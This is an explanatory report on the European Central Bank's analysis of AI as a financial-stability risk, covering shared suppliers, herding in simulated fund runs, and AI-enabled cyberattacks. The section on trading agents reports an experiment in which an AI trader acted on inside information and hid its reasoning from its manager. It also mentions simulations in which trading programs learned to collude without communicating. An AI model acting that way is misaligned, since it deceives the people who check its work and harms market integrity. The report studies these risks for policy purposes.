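# The European Central Bank's analysis of artificial intelligence as a risk to financial stability

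## The ECB's May 2024 framework for AI risk

The European Central Bank (ECB) is the central bank of the euro area, the EU countries that share the euro. Its main task is to keep prices stable. It also supervises the area's largest banks and monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. Since May 2024, its staff have published studies on whether artificial intelligence (AI) is one of those risks. If a bank loses money by relying on a faulty AI model, the harm falls mostly on that bank. The ECB's economists study when AI could harm the wider financial system, for instance because many banks and funds depend on the same few AI companies, or because similar models lead them all to sell the same assets. They also study AI-assisted cyberattacks and the share prices and debts of AI companies.

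AI has become a more prominent subject for central bankers since May 2024, when it was one of three special topics in the ECB's regular report on financial stability. At the ECB's annual conference in Sintra, Portugal, in the summer of 2026, central bankers broadly agreed that AI has the power to disrupt everything, including bank lending and financial markets, according to Reuters' *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026).

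### What the ECB does, and what makes a risk systemic

The ECB's *Financial stability* page defines financial stability as a condition in which the financial system can withstand shocks and the unravelling of financial imbalances. According to the ECB's *Spotlight on financial stability* (2016), this means that people can still reach their bank accounts, businesses can make and receive payments, investors can trade, and banks can borrow from each other or from the central bank.

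The ECB has two kinds of power here. As a supervisor, it examines banks individually, aiming to keep each one safe and sound, as Claudia Buch, chair of its Supervisory Board, puts it in the ECB's annual supervisory report (2026). From January 2026 it directly supervises 112 banking groups, according to the ECB's *Significance Assessment* (2025), while national authorities supervise another 2,139 smaller banks under ECB oversight. Its second power is macroprudential policy, which protects the system as a whole through rules and buffers, such as extra capital that all banks in a country must hold. National authorities usually set these measures, and the ECB can make them stricter. It can do this only for banks, not for investment funds, insurers and pension funds (the "non-banks"), although much of the worry about AI concerns how funds invest.

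The ECB can also warn of risks to financial stability through its non-binding *Financial Stability Review*, which it has published twice a year since December 2004. The Review contains a survey of risks and some longer studies called special features. Fell, Gardó and colleagues (2024), in *Communication for financial crisis prevention*, explain that its purpose is to make policymakers, the financial industry and the public aware of systemic risks, in the hope that firms act before a crisis forces them to.

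The framework defines systemic risk as the possibility that the financial system's services break down so badly that economic growth and welfare suffer materially. This risk can come from imbalances that build up over time, from large shocks that hit everyone together, or from contagion between firms and markets. The main concern is several institutions running short of cash or capital at the same moment, rather than one institution in distress after a fall in asset prices. Jean-Claude Trichet, then the ECB's president, pointed out in *Systemic Risk* (2009) that two firms that strike a deal have no incentive to count the effects of their risk-taking on third parties, so the risk to the system can exceed the sum of the individual risks. For example, when a bank with losses sells assets that few people want to buy, the price drops and every other holder of those assets has losses too.

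A credit model might underestimate the risk of lending to restaurants. If only one bank uses the model, that bank loses money while its competitors carry on lending. But if fifty banks use it, the same error leads them all to lend too much to restaurants, and all fifty cut their lending in the same months when the loans go bad.

### Gains and losses inside one firm

*The rise of artificial intelligence* (Leitner, Singh and colleagues, 2024), the special feature of May 2024, follows the same order, considering the single firm first and then the system. It focuses on foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on vast amounts of text, images and other data and that many different applications can build on. Generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound, is built on these models. The paper's definition of AI also includes older techniques, such as traditional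 statistical learning and chatbots that follow fixed if/else rules, but they receive less attention.

To use a foundation model, a firm needs training data, the model itself and a deployment, meaning a real task in a business process. Leitner and colleagues look for benefits and risks in each.

Foundation models widen the range of usable data because they can process reports, computer code, recorded speech and pictures as well as numbers. But they learn from raw material with little human intervention, so they may absorb and retain its errors and biases. Confidential data can also leak. Staff who type a client's details into a publicly available system may not know where those details end up. The same concern arises on a larger scale when a bank has an outside company's model trained further ("fine-tuned") on its internal records.

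Fine-tuning also makes the models very adaptable, since one base model can serve many specialised purposes. But the article identifies several weaknesses in the models. A model may systematically favour outcomes that treat some people unfairly, or "hallucinate", presenting false information as fact. Research cited in the article found factual errors in up to 46% of outputs. A model's knowledge may also stop at the date of its training data. People can hardly reconstruct how such a complicated model reached a prediction, so a bank may be unable to trace an error to its source or justify a decision to the customer it affects. A footnote raises, but does not answer, the question of who is accountable when the model malfunctions.

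Firms save money when they deploy AI, since it can take over tasks that people used to do. This is also when they find out how the model behaves, which nobody can predict well in advance for a new task. Leitner and colleagues add that staff may rely on the tool too much, and that criminals may adapt harmless models for fraud, market manipulation or cyberattacks. Four of their colleagues discuss this criminal use in a separate box.

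How much these benefits and risks matter depends on what a firm uses AI for. In trading and asset allocation, a model that gathers news and market data in real time may forecast better, but a firm that acts on a faulty forecast without checking it loses money. Automating back-office work lowers costs and removes some human error, but a critical process that runs on a model fails when the model does. Firms that cannot build their own foundation models also become more dependent on third-party providers. In dealings with customers, AI can match products to people better, but it can also discriminate in ways that are hard to notice. Risk management is probably the most delicate use. Banks could employ AI there to detect fraud, monitor capital and plan for cash shortages, but a model that fails weakens the department responsible for catching failures elsewhere. The framework therefore calls for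 both bank managers and supervisors to watch this use closely.

### The two amplifiers

None of these problems is systemic yet, but Leitner and colleagues name two amplifiers that could make them so. Technological penetration is how widely, and for how many tasks, financial firms use AI. Supplier concentration is how much they depend on the same or very similar foundation models from a few providers. If only a few institutions use AI and they buy from many suppliers, the risks stay at the level of the firm. If penetration and concentration are both high, any weakness that matters to one firm could affect financial stability. Leitner and colleagues expect the shift from the first situation to the second to be gradual, though not necessarily linear.

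They put no numbers on this, but an invented example shows the mechanism. Suppose that 100 banks each rely on a model with a 1% chance of failing in a given year. On average one bank a year runs into trouble, whoever supplies the models. If every bank has its own model and the failures are independent, the number of failures X follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of ten or more in one year is

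P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100−k), summed from k = 10 to 100 ≈ 0.00000008

or about one in 13 million. If all 100 banks share one model, there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail together.

With independent models, at least one bank has a failure in about 63% of years, so banks and supervisors get regular practice in handling failures. The shared model fails in only one year out of 100, so a supervisor who judged by past incidents would prefer it.

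The idea of an amplifier fits the cases in between less well. If four suppliers serve 25 banks each and fail independently, the chance that at least 25 banks fail in the same year is about 3.9%, roughly four times the chance of a mass failure under a single supplier. The chance of losing all 100 falls to one in 100 million. Four suppliers are therefore safer than one only if the system can survive 25 simultaneous failures. Penetration limits how many banks can fail, so if only five of the 100 banks used AI, even a shared model could bring down no more than five.

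Actual outcomes will differ from this scale, because a bank with a second supplier or a manual fallback can keep working through an outage. The second amplifier also covers both common supply and similar judgement, which need not go together. Two companies that train on much the same data may sell models that make the same mistakes. Two banks that fine-tune the same base model on their own records may get different answers from it, and still both lose service when the provider's systems go down. The number of suppliers is therefore a fair guide to the danger of an outage, but a much poorer guide to the danger that everyone reaches the same judgements.

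### Three channels to the system

Given high penetration and concentration, Leitner and colleagues see the damage arriving in three ways.

One channel is operational. Firms replace staff with AI in core functions and rely on it too heavily, so flaws, breakdowns and cyberattacks do more harm. Reliance on a small number of suppliers makes this worse, because each supplier becomes a single point of failure whose breakdown interrupts many financial firms at once. In the terms of Fell and colleagues, the dependence is a vulnerability, which can exist for years without doing harm, and the outage or attack is the trigger. The 100-bank example fits this channel best, and the channel is the most straightforward of the three because it requires no theory of how market participants think.

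Another risk comes from competition among financial firms. AI may require large upfront investments, which are easier for big institutions with good data and established supplier networks. Some smaller firms could miss the transition, fall permanently behind and leave the market. The remaining firms, or technology companies that move into finance, would then grow larger, and more of them would become too big to fail, meaning so large and so entangled with others that a sudden collapse would badly hurt the rest of the financial system and the economy.

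This argument is looser than the operational one. It depends on fixed costs and access to data, and only slightly on the second amplifier, since it would hold even if there were hundreds of AI suppliers. The two channels can also conflict. A small bank that can rent a good model cheaply may keep up with its larger rivals, which makes banking less concentrated but adds a customer to the shared supplier. Leitner and colleagues mention that open-source models could make it easier for firms to develop AI in-house. That would help with both banking concentration and reliance on shared suppliers, if the smaller firms have the staff to do it.

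The remaining channel concerns how investors process information. The framework describes AI as a filter through which they gather, analyse and assess it. If increasingly similar filters with the same built-in biases come into wide use, investors interpret information more uniformly and err in the same direction. Asset prices then drift away from what the assets are worth and move more closely together. The result may be herding, where many investors act in the same direction at the same time, or a bubble, followed by a costly correction. Small investors could add to these effects if they all take advice from similar tools.

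The ECB has long worried about herding, but AI could cause it in a new way. In Trichet's account, fund managers and loan officers ignore their private information and copy others because their pay and reputation depend on how they perform relative to the market. He wanted more transparency, and blamed the lack of it in particular for herding. Investors who use similar AI models can herd without copying anyone. Each may believe it has done its own analysis, unaware that its competitors have asked a similar model a similar question. Publishing more about banks and securities would not solve this, because investors would still use similar models to interpret the extra information. Addressing it would require someone to know which models firms use and what they use them for.

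### What the authors could measure in 2024

Leitner and colleagues acknowledge that any discussion of AI's systemic consequences is "largely based on conjecture". The ECB has quantitative tools for systemic risk, such as stress tests of the whole banking sector and analysis of the networks that connect firms. The feature applies none of them to AI and gives no probability or estimated loss for any of its three channels. Fell's slides presenting the issue that month, *Financial Stability Review* (2024), list the channels as possible future risks.

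The ECB's analysis used one indicator of supplier concentration, the share of private equity and venture capital that went to the largest AI start-ups. Its sample covered start-ups that build general-purpose AI platforms and had raised at least €100 million. By December 2023, four companies had received just over half of the sample's total funding, and 175 others shared the rest. The ECB treats this figure as a lower limit for generative AI, because the total includes money from before the boom and the largest recipients all work on generative models. The figure supports the claim that few companies could afford to build such models. It is only an indirect measure of supplier concentration, however, because investment in start-ups does not show how many banks used the same model, and the sample leaves out large listed technology companies that pay for AI development from their own revenue.

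The evidence on penetration was even weaker. It came from a summer 2022 survey of 105 large banks that the ECB supervises directly. The ECB's summary, *Banks' digital transformation* (2023), warned that the banks' self-assessments still needed validation. The fuller results, in the ECB's *Take-aways from the horizontal assessment of the survey on digital transformation* (2023), showed that 60% of the banks already used AI, mostly for chatbots, credit scoring and algorithmic trading, though it mattered less to their business than cloud computing did. The banks answered before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the survey left out generative AI, the subject of the feature, as Leitner and colleagues note.

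The feature's only evidence on generative AI came from market contacts, who told the ECB that its use was at an early stage and that euro area institutions might adopt it more slowly than firms in other sectors, partly because of the risks to their reputation. The herding argument depends largely on the behaviour of funds and other non-banks, but the feature gives no adoption figure for them and only cites a study by the EU's securities regulator, which found that AI use was rising. One result of the bank survey is relevant to the framework. Banks preferred to carry out their digital plans with outside partners, mostly by buying software services, and they already named dependence on third parties among their main risks. This practice of buying from outside predates generative AI. A follow-up study of November 2026 used newer surveys, as EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks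 to financial stability* (2026) reported.

### How much rests on a low opinion of AI

The feature gives a low estimate of what the models can do. It repeats the label "stochastic parrots", for systems that string text together by probability without grasping its logic, and suggests that the word "intelligence" may be a misnomer. It cites *Testing the cognitive limits of large language models* (Perez-Cruz and Shin, 2024), which reports an experiment on GPT-4, then a leading model from OpenAI. The researchers gave GPT-4 a well-known puzzle in which the solver must work out a birthday from what two people say about their own and each other's knowledge. GPT-4 solved it perfectly in three runs with the original wording. In three runs with different names and months, its reasoning broke down, and at times it still referred to May and June, which no longer appeared in the puzzle. In one of those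 runs it reached the right date anyway, without giving a valid reason.

Six runs of one model on one puzzle were weak evidence even then, and the parrot view is best read as a belief of early 2024. AI systems have since advanced well beyond tests of this kind and now carry out long stretches of reasoning and research. In March 2026 an ECB speaker said that they can meaningfully accelerate scientific discovery and are set to make the economy's productive capacity grow faster.

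Some of the framework depended on the old view. The risks of faulty forecasts, hallucinated facts and unreliable risk models all shrink as the models improve, at least per decision. The main reason the market contacts gave for expecting slow adoption also weakens. The operational channel hardly depends on the old view, because outages and leaks of confidential data can affect good models as well as poor ones. The argument about market concentration would also still hold, since it concerns who can pay.

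Better models may even strengthen the amplifiers, because firms hand more tasks to a tool that works well, check it less and keep fewer people who could do the job without it. In the 100-bank example, a shared model that fails once in a thousand years instead of once in a hundred is a real improvement, but a failure still affects all 100 banks, and by then they may have nobody left to do the work by hand. Herding is the hardest case to judge. Leitner and colleagues describe it mainly as the spread of a common bias, and better models may have less bias. But investors who correctly conclude on the same morning that a bond is overpriced will still all try to sell it at once, and how far the price falls depends on who is left to buy.

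### A conditional call for rules

The ECB's May 2024 feature calls for close monitoring of AI across the financial system and says regulatory initiatives "may need to be considered" if market failures become apparent that existing prudential rules cannot tackle. Cyprus Mail covered this under the headline *AI's use in finance may need new rules, ECB says* (2024). The feature also points to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, a general law that addresses certain uses of AI, which is a separate issue from how many banks rely on one supplier.

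Caution was reasonable with so little evidence. A central bank that warns too early raises a false alarm and loses credibility, as Fell and colleagues observe, and one that warns too late misses the crisis. But waiting for market failure to become apparent before regulating suits some of the risks better than others. Biased lending or the steady growth of a few large banks would show up in data long before it threatened the system. The flaw in a shared model that rarely fails would not show up until the model failed, so the market failure might become apparent only in the crisis itself. By November 2026 the ECB no longer treated the dependence as hypothetical. The foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) lists heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers among the things that already add to operational risk.

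## Shared AI providers and similar behaviour: the evidence of 2026

Nearly nine in ten of the large banks the ECB supervises now use generative AI. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, gave that figure on 1 October 2026 in her speech *Where AI risks meet* (2026), according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). In the ECB's survey of summer 2022, 60% used AI of any kind. Technological penetration, one of the two amplifiers in the 2024 framework, has therefore risen. Figures on supplier concentration remain scarce, and economists have only begun to run experiments on whether similar models make investors act alike.

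### How banks and funds use AI

The ECB examined AI adoption again in a November 2026 special feature, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), which draws on recent surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and new research. According to EconoTimes' report on the feature, banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management.

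Across the wider economy, about 20% of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, some 6.5 percentage points more than in 2024, according to data the feature takes from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Use was higher in northern countries than in the south and east. In US surveys, finance, information technology and professional services are among the heavier users, while manufacturing lags.

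Weistroffer warns against comparing such surveys directly, because their definitions, populations and questions differ. A bank may count as an AI user whether it screens loan applicants with AI or just has one department that summarises documents with a chatbot. Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* cites research by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance which found that 81% of surveyed financial firms were adopting AI at "some level", a phrase that covers a wide range of use. An industry speaker in Eurofi's *Scaling AI in the EU financial sector* (2026), a record of a discussion between firms and regulators, said that actual use may also be higher than firms report. This is plausible, since managers who answer surveys may not know what their staff do with public chatbots.

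How much firms let AI do unsupervised matters more for financial stability than how many firms use it. The feature cites an index from the AI company Anthropic, which tracks conversations with its assistant Claude. Between January and August 2025, the share of task-oriented conversations in which users handed a task over, rather than working through it with the assistant, rose from 27% to 39%. The index covers users of all kinds, not banks specifically. Lagarde said that most uses in finance still involve limited autonomy. In a 2026 survey, 5% of asset managers said they gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. That figure is a share of firms and doesn't show how much money they manage.

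### Different tasks, same provider

According to the November feature, institutions that use the same technology can face shared risks even when they use it for different tasks. A supervisor who looked only for firms that use it in the same way would miss their dependence on a common provider. This dependence extends to cloud services, so models that a bank buys from two companies may run in the same data centres.

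In June 2026 European users lost access to two advanced AI models at once. Lagarde said the provider had suspended access because a US export-control directive covered the models. The general-use model became available again weeks later, but the other stayed open only to organisations that the US administration had vetted. Raconteur describes a similar problem in Britain, where banks had only limited access to Anthropic's Mythos model and the government's AI adviser spoke of a wake-up call.

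Having several suppliers gives little protection against this kind of event. In the earlier example with 100 banks and four suppliers, the suppliers failed independently. But one government can restrict several suppliers on the same day, and the most advanced models come mainly from the United States and China. A bank with contracts at three American companies could use the other two if one had an outage, but a US export ban could cut it off from all three.

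EU authorities already have some power over shared providers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires them to keep a register of their contracts with technology providers and to plan their exit from services that support critical functions. The EU's supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets use these registers to designate certain providers as critical to the financial system. One of the three authorities then becomes each designated provider's lead overseer and can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes, for instance to security or the use of subcontractors. A provider that withholds information faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

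The recommendations have less force. A provider has 60 days to say that it will follow them or explain why not, and the overseer can make an inadequate answer public. If the risk remains, the financial firms' supervisors (the ECB, for the largest banks) can as a last resort order the firms to suspend or end their use of the service. Such an order is awkward to use against a provider that everyone shares, because it would cause the interruption that the law is meant to prevent. A gradual withdrawal would do less harm if the banks had another supplier ready.

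The first list of critical providers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no company that specialises in developing AI models. Weistroffer calls for stronger oversight of critical providers, better data on AI use, and changes to market safeguards and supervisors' capabilities. The request for data is probably the most basic. DORA's registers record contracts and the functions they support, which helps with the risk of an outage, but they do not show whether many funds are putting the same question to the same model. Inspections under DORA also could not have stopped the June cut-off, because the provider was acting on a directive from its own government.

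### Losses through borrowers

A bank can lose money because of AI even if it doesn't use AI itself. Suppose a bank has lent to a dozen companies that run call centres. If AI takes over much of their work, their revenues fall in the same few years and many of the loans go bad together. The 2024 framework focused mainly on financial firms' own use of AI, whereas the 2026 feature also covers their exposure to other businesses that AI is changing. This risk can arise even if few financial firms use AI and those that do have different suppliers.

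The feature introduces an indicator of companies' exposure to AI-related opportunities and risks. By this measure, a sizeable share of companies are exposed, mostly in information technology and finance. Because the indicator combines opportunities with risks, it gives lenders a starting point but not an estimate of losses. A software company could count as exposed whether AI will halve its costs or replace its product, though default is likely only in the second case. According to the companies chapter of the November 2026 *Financial Stability Review*, AI-related exposures also increase the risks of firms already sensitive to interest rates, energy costs and trade.

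### Thirty investors and one fund

The claim that similar AI leads to herding is harder to examine with surveys, because few funds yet let AI decide on its own. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) instead built a simulated investment fund with AI programs as its investors. One of the four economists works at the ECB, and the others work at Germany's central bank, Stanford University and the University of Naples Federico II. Their working paper, *Ex Machina*, gives the full account.

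Fifty investors each hold one share in the fund. Twenty are passive and never withdraw. The other thirty decide, without consulting each other, whether to redeem their share now or stay until the fund's investments mature. An investor who redeems gets 1 for certain. To pay out that 1, however, the fund must sell assets worth 1.25, because it has to sell in a hurry, and the loss falls on those who stay. What remains then grows according to the strength of the economy, a number θ between 0 and 1. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives

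2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

When θ is below 0.5, staying pays less than 1 even if nobody else leaves, so everyone should redeem. When θ is above about 0.77, staying pays more than 1 even if the other 29 active investors all leave, so everyone should stay. Between these limits, the right choice depends on what the others do. The payoffs with θ at 0.6 are as follows.

| Other investors who redeem | Payoff from staying | Payoff from redeeming |
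|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 29 | 0.79 | 1 |

An investor who expects few withdrawals should stay, and one who expects many should withdraw. Either expectation comes true if every investor holds it. All thirty would be better off staying, so a mass withdrawal here is a panic, like a run on a sound bank.

### Trial and error produces a run

Some of the simulated investors used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a score for each action in each situation, and after trying an action it moves that score a little towards the payoff. In this experiment the new score was 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest payoff. At first the program acts almost at random to explore, and over time it increasingly picks whichever action has the higher score. Each training run had 500,000 rounds, and the economists repeated it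 25 times.

In the basic version of the game, the Q-learning investors coordinated perfectly, all redeeming when θ was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was above. An investor who assumes that every other investor decides by tossing a coin would switch at the same point. Unnecessary runs occurred only in the narrow range of θ between 0.5 and 0.56.

Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default. Investors who stayed now received their share of a doubled return with probability θ, and nothing otherwise. The average payoff was the same as before, so in theory an investor who cares only about averages should behave the same way. But the Q-learning investors behaved very differently, and in most situations they all ended up redeeming, even when θ was above 0.77 and staying was the better choice whatever the others did. Staying was truly stable only when θ was 1 and default was impossible.

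The economists attribute this to the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself once and afterwards avoids cold stoves too. If θ = 0.8 and everyone stays, the score for staying hovers around 1.6, well above the 1 from redeeming. Five defaults in a row bring it down to about 0.94. Such a streak has only a 0.03% chance, but it is likely to happen over thousands of rounds. From then on the program usually redeems and receives 1. Because it also explores less over time, it has ever fewer chances to learn that staying would have paid more. Meanwhile, each investor who leaves lowers the payoff for those who remain.

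### Language models disagree with themselves

The other investors were thirty copies of one large language model, R1-0528 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each copy received the same written description of the game, including the payoff formula, and decided once. The economists set the model's randomness to its minimum.

When redeeming or staying was clearly right, all thirty investors chose correctly. Default risk made almost no difference, since the models calculated the average payoff and acted on it. In the middle range, they split between redeeming and staying. Anand and colleagues used another language model to sort each investor's written reasoning by its assumptions about the others. At θ = 0.55, some copies expected everyone to settle on the outcome that was best for all, and stayed. Others expected the rest to play safe, gave each of them even odds of leaving, or prepared for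 the worst case, and all of these redeemed.

The copies' estimates of how many departures would make staying no longer worthwhile matched the theoretical value almost exactly. But the theory does not determine what to expect of other investors in this range, and tiny numerical differences between runs of the model were enough to change its conclusion.

The copies began to reason alike when each received a slightly inaccurate private estimate of θ instead of the true value. Each expected the others to redeem if their estimates fell below some threshold, and followed the same rule itself. The ECB bulletin says this led the models to take the same action, but the paper reports that at θ = 0.55, 16 copies redeemed and 14 stayed, because they applied a common rule to different estimates. Private estimates also kept the Q-learning investors from all redeeming at once in the version without default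 risk, though they still redeemed too often when the estimates were imprecise.

This complicates Trichet's proposed remedy for herding, which was more transparency. In this game, the language models formed a common expectation when they received slightly different private information, but not when they all received the same precise information.

### Same model, different behaviour

Both results support the earlier point that the number of suppliers is a poor guide to herding. Thirty copies of one model with identical instructions did not all act alike, although this is close to the most extreme supplier concentration possible. The Q-learning programs ran in unison even though they had no common supplier and each kept its own scores. Knowing how the systems learn and what experience they have had would help more than counting suppliers.

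The language models' disagreement also has a drawback for stability, because a fund manager who cannot tell whether five investors or twenty-five will leave does not know how much cash to hold. The main worry about herding in Leitner and colleagues' framework was that a shared model would misread information and mislead everyone who relied on it. The experiment did not test this, because the economists gave the investors either the correct θ or an estimate whose errors were independent of anyone else's. The results suggest that if a shared model estimated θ at 0.45 for a fund whose true θ was 0.6, all thirty copies would redeem, because redeeming is the clear choice at 0.45.

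Anand and colleagues conclude that the type of AI, which they call its architecture, is itself a source of financial instability. Their comparison does not fully isolate the effect of architecture, because the language models were given the payoff formula while the Q-learning programs had to infer everything from their earnings. A trading program given the probability of default would be less likely to overreact to a streak of bad luck. Some of the difference in behaviour may therefore come from the information available to each type of AI rather than from its architecture.

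Another simulation, *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), gives a less reassuring picture of language models. It placed agents built on a broad set of leading models in simulated bank runs, debt renewal and crowdfunding. Substantial fragility appeared across model families, even though nobody had told the agents to destabilise anything. These environments changed as the agents acted, whereas the DeepSeek investors made a single decision and never saw what the others had done. Real investors watch prices and news, so the changing environments are closer to a real market in that respect.

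Neither result can be used to forecast what would happen at an actual fund. Real fund managers can hold extra cash or, in some cases, suspend withdrawals. Their clients include pension schemes and households that need money at different times and for different reasons. No trading firm has experienced hundreds of thousands of rounds of possible default, but a firm might well train a program on that many simulated rounds, and the hot stove effect would then be a practical concern. According to the bulletin, algorithms based on machine learning account for 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. Those algorithms mostly do things other than decide whether to leave a fund, and many are more complex than the simple Q-learning in the experiment.

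### Trading agents, seen from Frankfurt and London

Lagarde is concerned about AI agents, which pursue a goal over several steps with little human direction and are beginning to take more discretion over trading strategies. She repeated a warning from the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that she also chairs, that similar models could react to a shock in the same way and reinforce price movements. She also cited simulations in which AI trading programs learned to collude without communicating. The investors in Anand and colleagues' fund also settled on a shared outcome, but the resulting run left all of them worse off, whereas collusion is profitable for every program involved. In both cases, a regulator would find no messages or agreements between the programs.

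In another experiment that Lagarde mentioned, an AI model in the role of a trader acted on inside information and then hid its reasoning from its manager. If agents can mislead the people who check them, requiring a person to approve each trade offers less protection than it seems to.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, thinks such a rule is unlikely to be realistic for every action. In *Agents of change*, her speech to the ECB's Sintra forum in June, Breeden (2026) agreed that trading firms so far mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but she put more weight on how soon this could change. The length of software task that the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024, and she suspected the pace had since increased.

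The two central bankers also stress different remedies. Lagarde's are largely diplomatic. She wants global cooperation on the most advanced models, and pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals while remaining rivals, as Anadolu Ajansı's *ECB Başkanı Christine Lagarde’dan yapay zeka uyarısı* reported. She said it would be short-sighted for the United States to see a global agreement only as something that slows it down. Breeden also called for international cooperation, but she said more about the design of agents and markets. The Bank of England is running simulations with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of an agent cause herding. Breeden suggested that developers might write public policy aims into agents' objectives, and that markets might need a kill switch to limit or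 stop trading everywhere if faulty models caused a meltdown.

In November, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that AI agents could move deposits faster than banks can respond, and raised the problem of traders using a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). The same month, Cornelia Holthausen, who heads the ECB's work on financial stability, said that rapid advances in technology pose multiple risks, in remarks that gave Central Banking's *AI may be going too far, too fast* (2026) its headline.

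Anand and colleagues also mention trading halts as a possible safeguard. A halt gives people time to check whether the models are wrong. This would help in a run like that of the Q-learning investors, who fled a sound fund. But investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it begins, and agents can sell very quickly. The ECB could not impose a halt on funds or share markets by itself, because its macroprudential powers cover only banks.

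## AI and cyberattacks on banks

Unlike the model failures and fund runs described so far, cyberattacks are deliberate, and an attacker can search for the system whose failure would do the most damage. In May 2024 ECB economists expected AI to help both attackers and defenders, and could not say which side would gain more. In July 2026 the ECB asked the chief executives of the largest euro area banks for written plans to protect their banks against AI-enabled attacks. By November Lagarde considered such threats her biggest immediate concern for global finance, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026).

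### An undecided contest in 2024

The earlier view comes from a box by Sándor Gardó, Benjamin Klaus, Luca Mingarelli and Jonas Wendelborn, published with the feature by Leitner and colleagues. The box describes two ways in which a cyber incident can become systemic. An incident may hit many institutions at once because they use the same program or service provider, or it may start at one institution and spread through operational, financial and confidence links.

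Suppose attackers disable a bank that processes payments for smaller banks. The smaller banks' customers can no longer pay their bills, which is the operational link. The disabled bank also fails to repay what it owes other banks that evening, leaving them short of cash. Customers of an unaffected bank read the news and withdraw their savings in case their bank is attacked next. False rumours on social media may damage confidence and set off the same rush even without a successful attack.

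AI helps defenders mainly because it can process far more security data than people can. It can monitor a network in real time, detect unusual behaviour by staff, and stop sensitive files from leaving the bank. It can also make up for a shortage of security experts. AI also lowers the skill needed to start carrying out attacks and makes professional attackers more effective, for example by helping them find weaknesses or avoid detection. Attackers can also manipulate the output of an AI tool that a bank's staff trust.

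The four economists called this an arms race and thought the advantage might shift between attackers and defenders over time. They concluded only that banks and supervisors should monitor developments closely, and added that at least some euro area countries could improve their defences by international standards.

### What the phishing figures can show

The box's most specific evidence is on phishing, in which a criminal poses as someone trustworthy to obtain passwords or other access. AI can help by writing fluent, personal messages in large numbers and imitating a colleague's voice or face. At the end of 2023, over a fifth of detected phishing activity targeted the financial sector, second only to social media. The two are connected because criminals can use what they learn from a person's social media profile to break into their employer's systems.

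Detected phishing had grown considerably in the preceding couple of years, as AI models became widely available. The timing is consistent with AI having caused the growth but does not prove it. The figures are counts of unique phishing websites detected, so better detection would also raise the total. The total would also rise if a gang replaced one website with ten short-lived ones, even if it reached no more victims. The data do not show who used AI to write the messages, how many people the messages deceived, or how much money banks lost.

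The box also reports a marked rise in publicly disclosed cyberattacks of all kinds, and links some of the peaks to the US elections of 2016 and 2020 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Because political events alone can produce a rise like this, AI's contribution is even harder to isolate.

### A test of recovery

The ECB ran a cyber stress test of 109 banks in 2024. Its scenario assumed that every preventive measure had failed and that an attack had severely damaged the databases behind each bank's core systems. The banks had to show how they would respond and recover, which included activating their crisis plans, informing customers and authorities, working out which services had stopped, and restoring them. Supervisors asked 28 of the banks to carry out an actual recovery exercise and visited them.

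The ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. Some had to prepare for a wider range of attacks, meet their own recovery targets, or better assess their dependence on critical outside technology providers. The Next Web's *ECB’s Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026) reports that the banks have since addressed most of the weaknesses.

The Next Web also describes the scenario as an AI-powered attack, while the ECB calls the exercise a cyber-resilience stress test. The difference hardly matters for recovery, because a bank restores a damaged database in much the same way however the attackers got in. AI matters more for how often banks would need to recover and how many would need to do so in the same week. A bank that could recover in two days if it were the only one hit may take much longer if fifty others are asking the same software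 supplier for help.

### Less time to repair

In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, initially to a restricted group of users. The model is particularly good at finding weaknesses in computer systems (Euronews, 2026). In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, it completed 68.6% of expert-level tasks that required finding and exploiting a weakness the testers had planted.

AI models that help attackers exploit software flaws shorten the time banks have to fix them. When a software company discovers a flaw, it issues a correction, or patch, that every user must install. Suppose a bank needs 30 days to test and install a patch. If attackers need 45 days to turn the flaw into a working attack, the bank finishes in time. If AI cuts that to three days, the bank is exposed for 27 days.

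ECB supervisors spent several weeks in the spring asking banks how well prepared they were. At a meeting in late May, Luis de Guindos, then the ECB's outgoing vice-president, told the banks that they were broadly not ready and needed to spend more and patch sooner, according to CPO Magazine's *ECB Warning to Euro Banks*. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. In a public warning in July, it said that the most advanced models give attackers an advantage in the short to medium term, though they are likely to strengthen defences eventually.

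### Lagarde's comparison with nuclear treaties

Lagarde told a conference on work and AI in Venice on 17 June that financial crises had destroyed more jobs and savings than technology ever had. She called for global rules on AI, modelled on the Cold War agreements to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and said that bank chief executives would receive a letter about AI attacks. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU: Lagarde says we are deeply vulnerable when it comes to AI*, she described that month's cut-off of two American models as a reminder of Europe's vulnerability.

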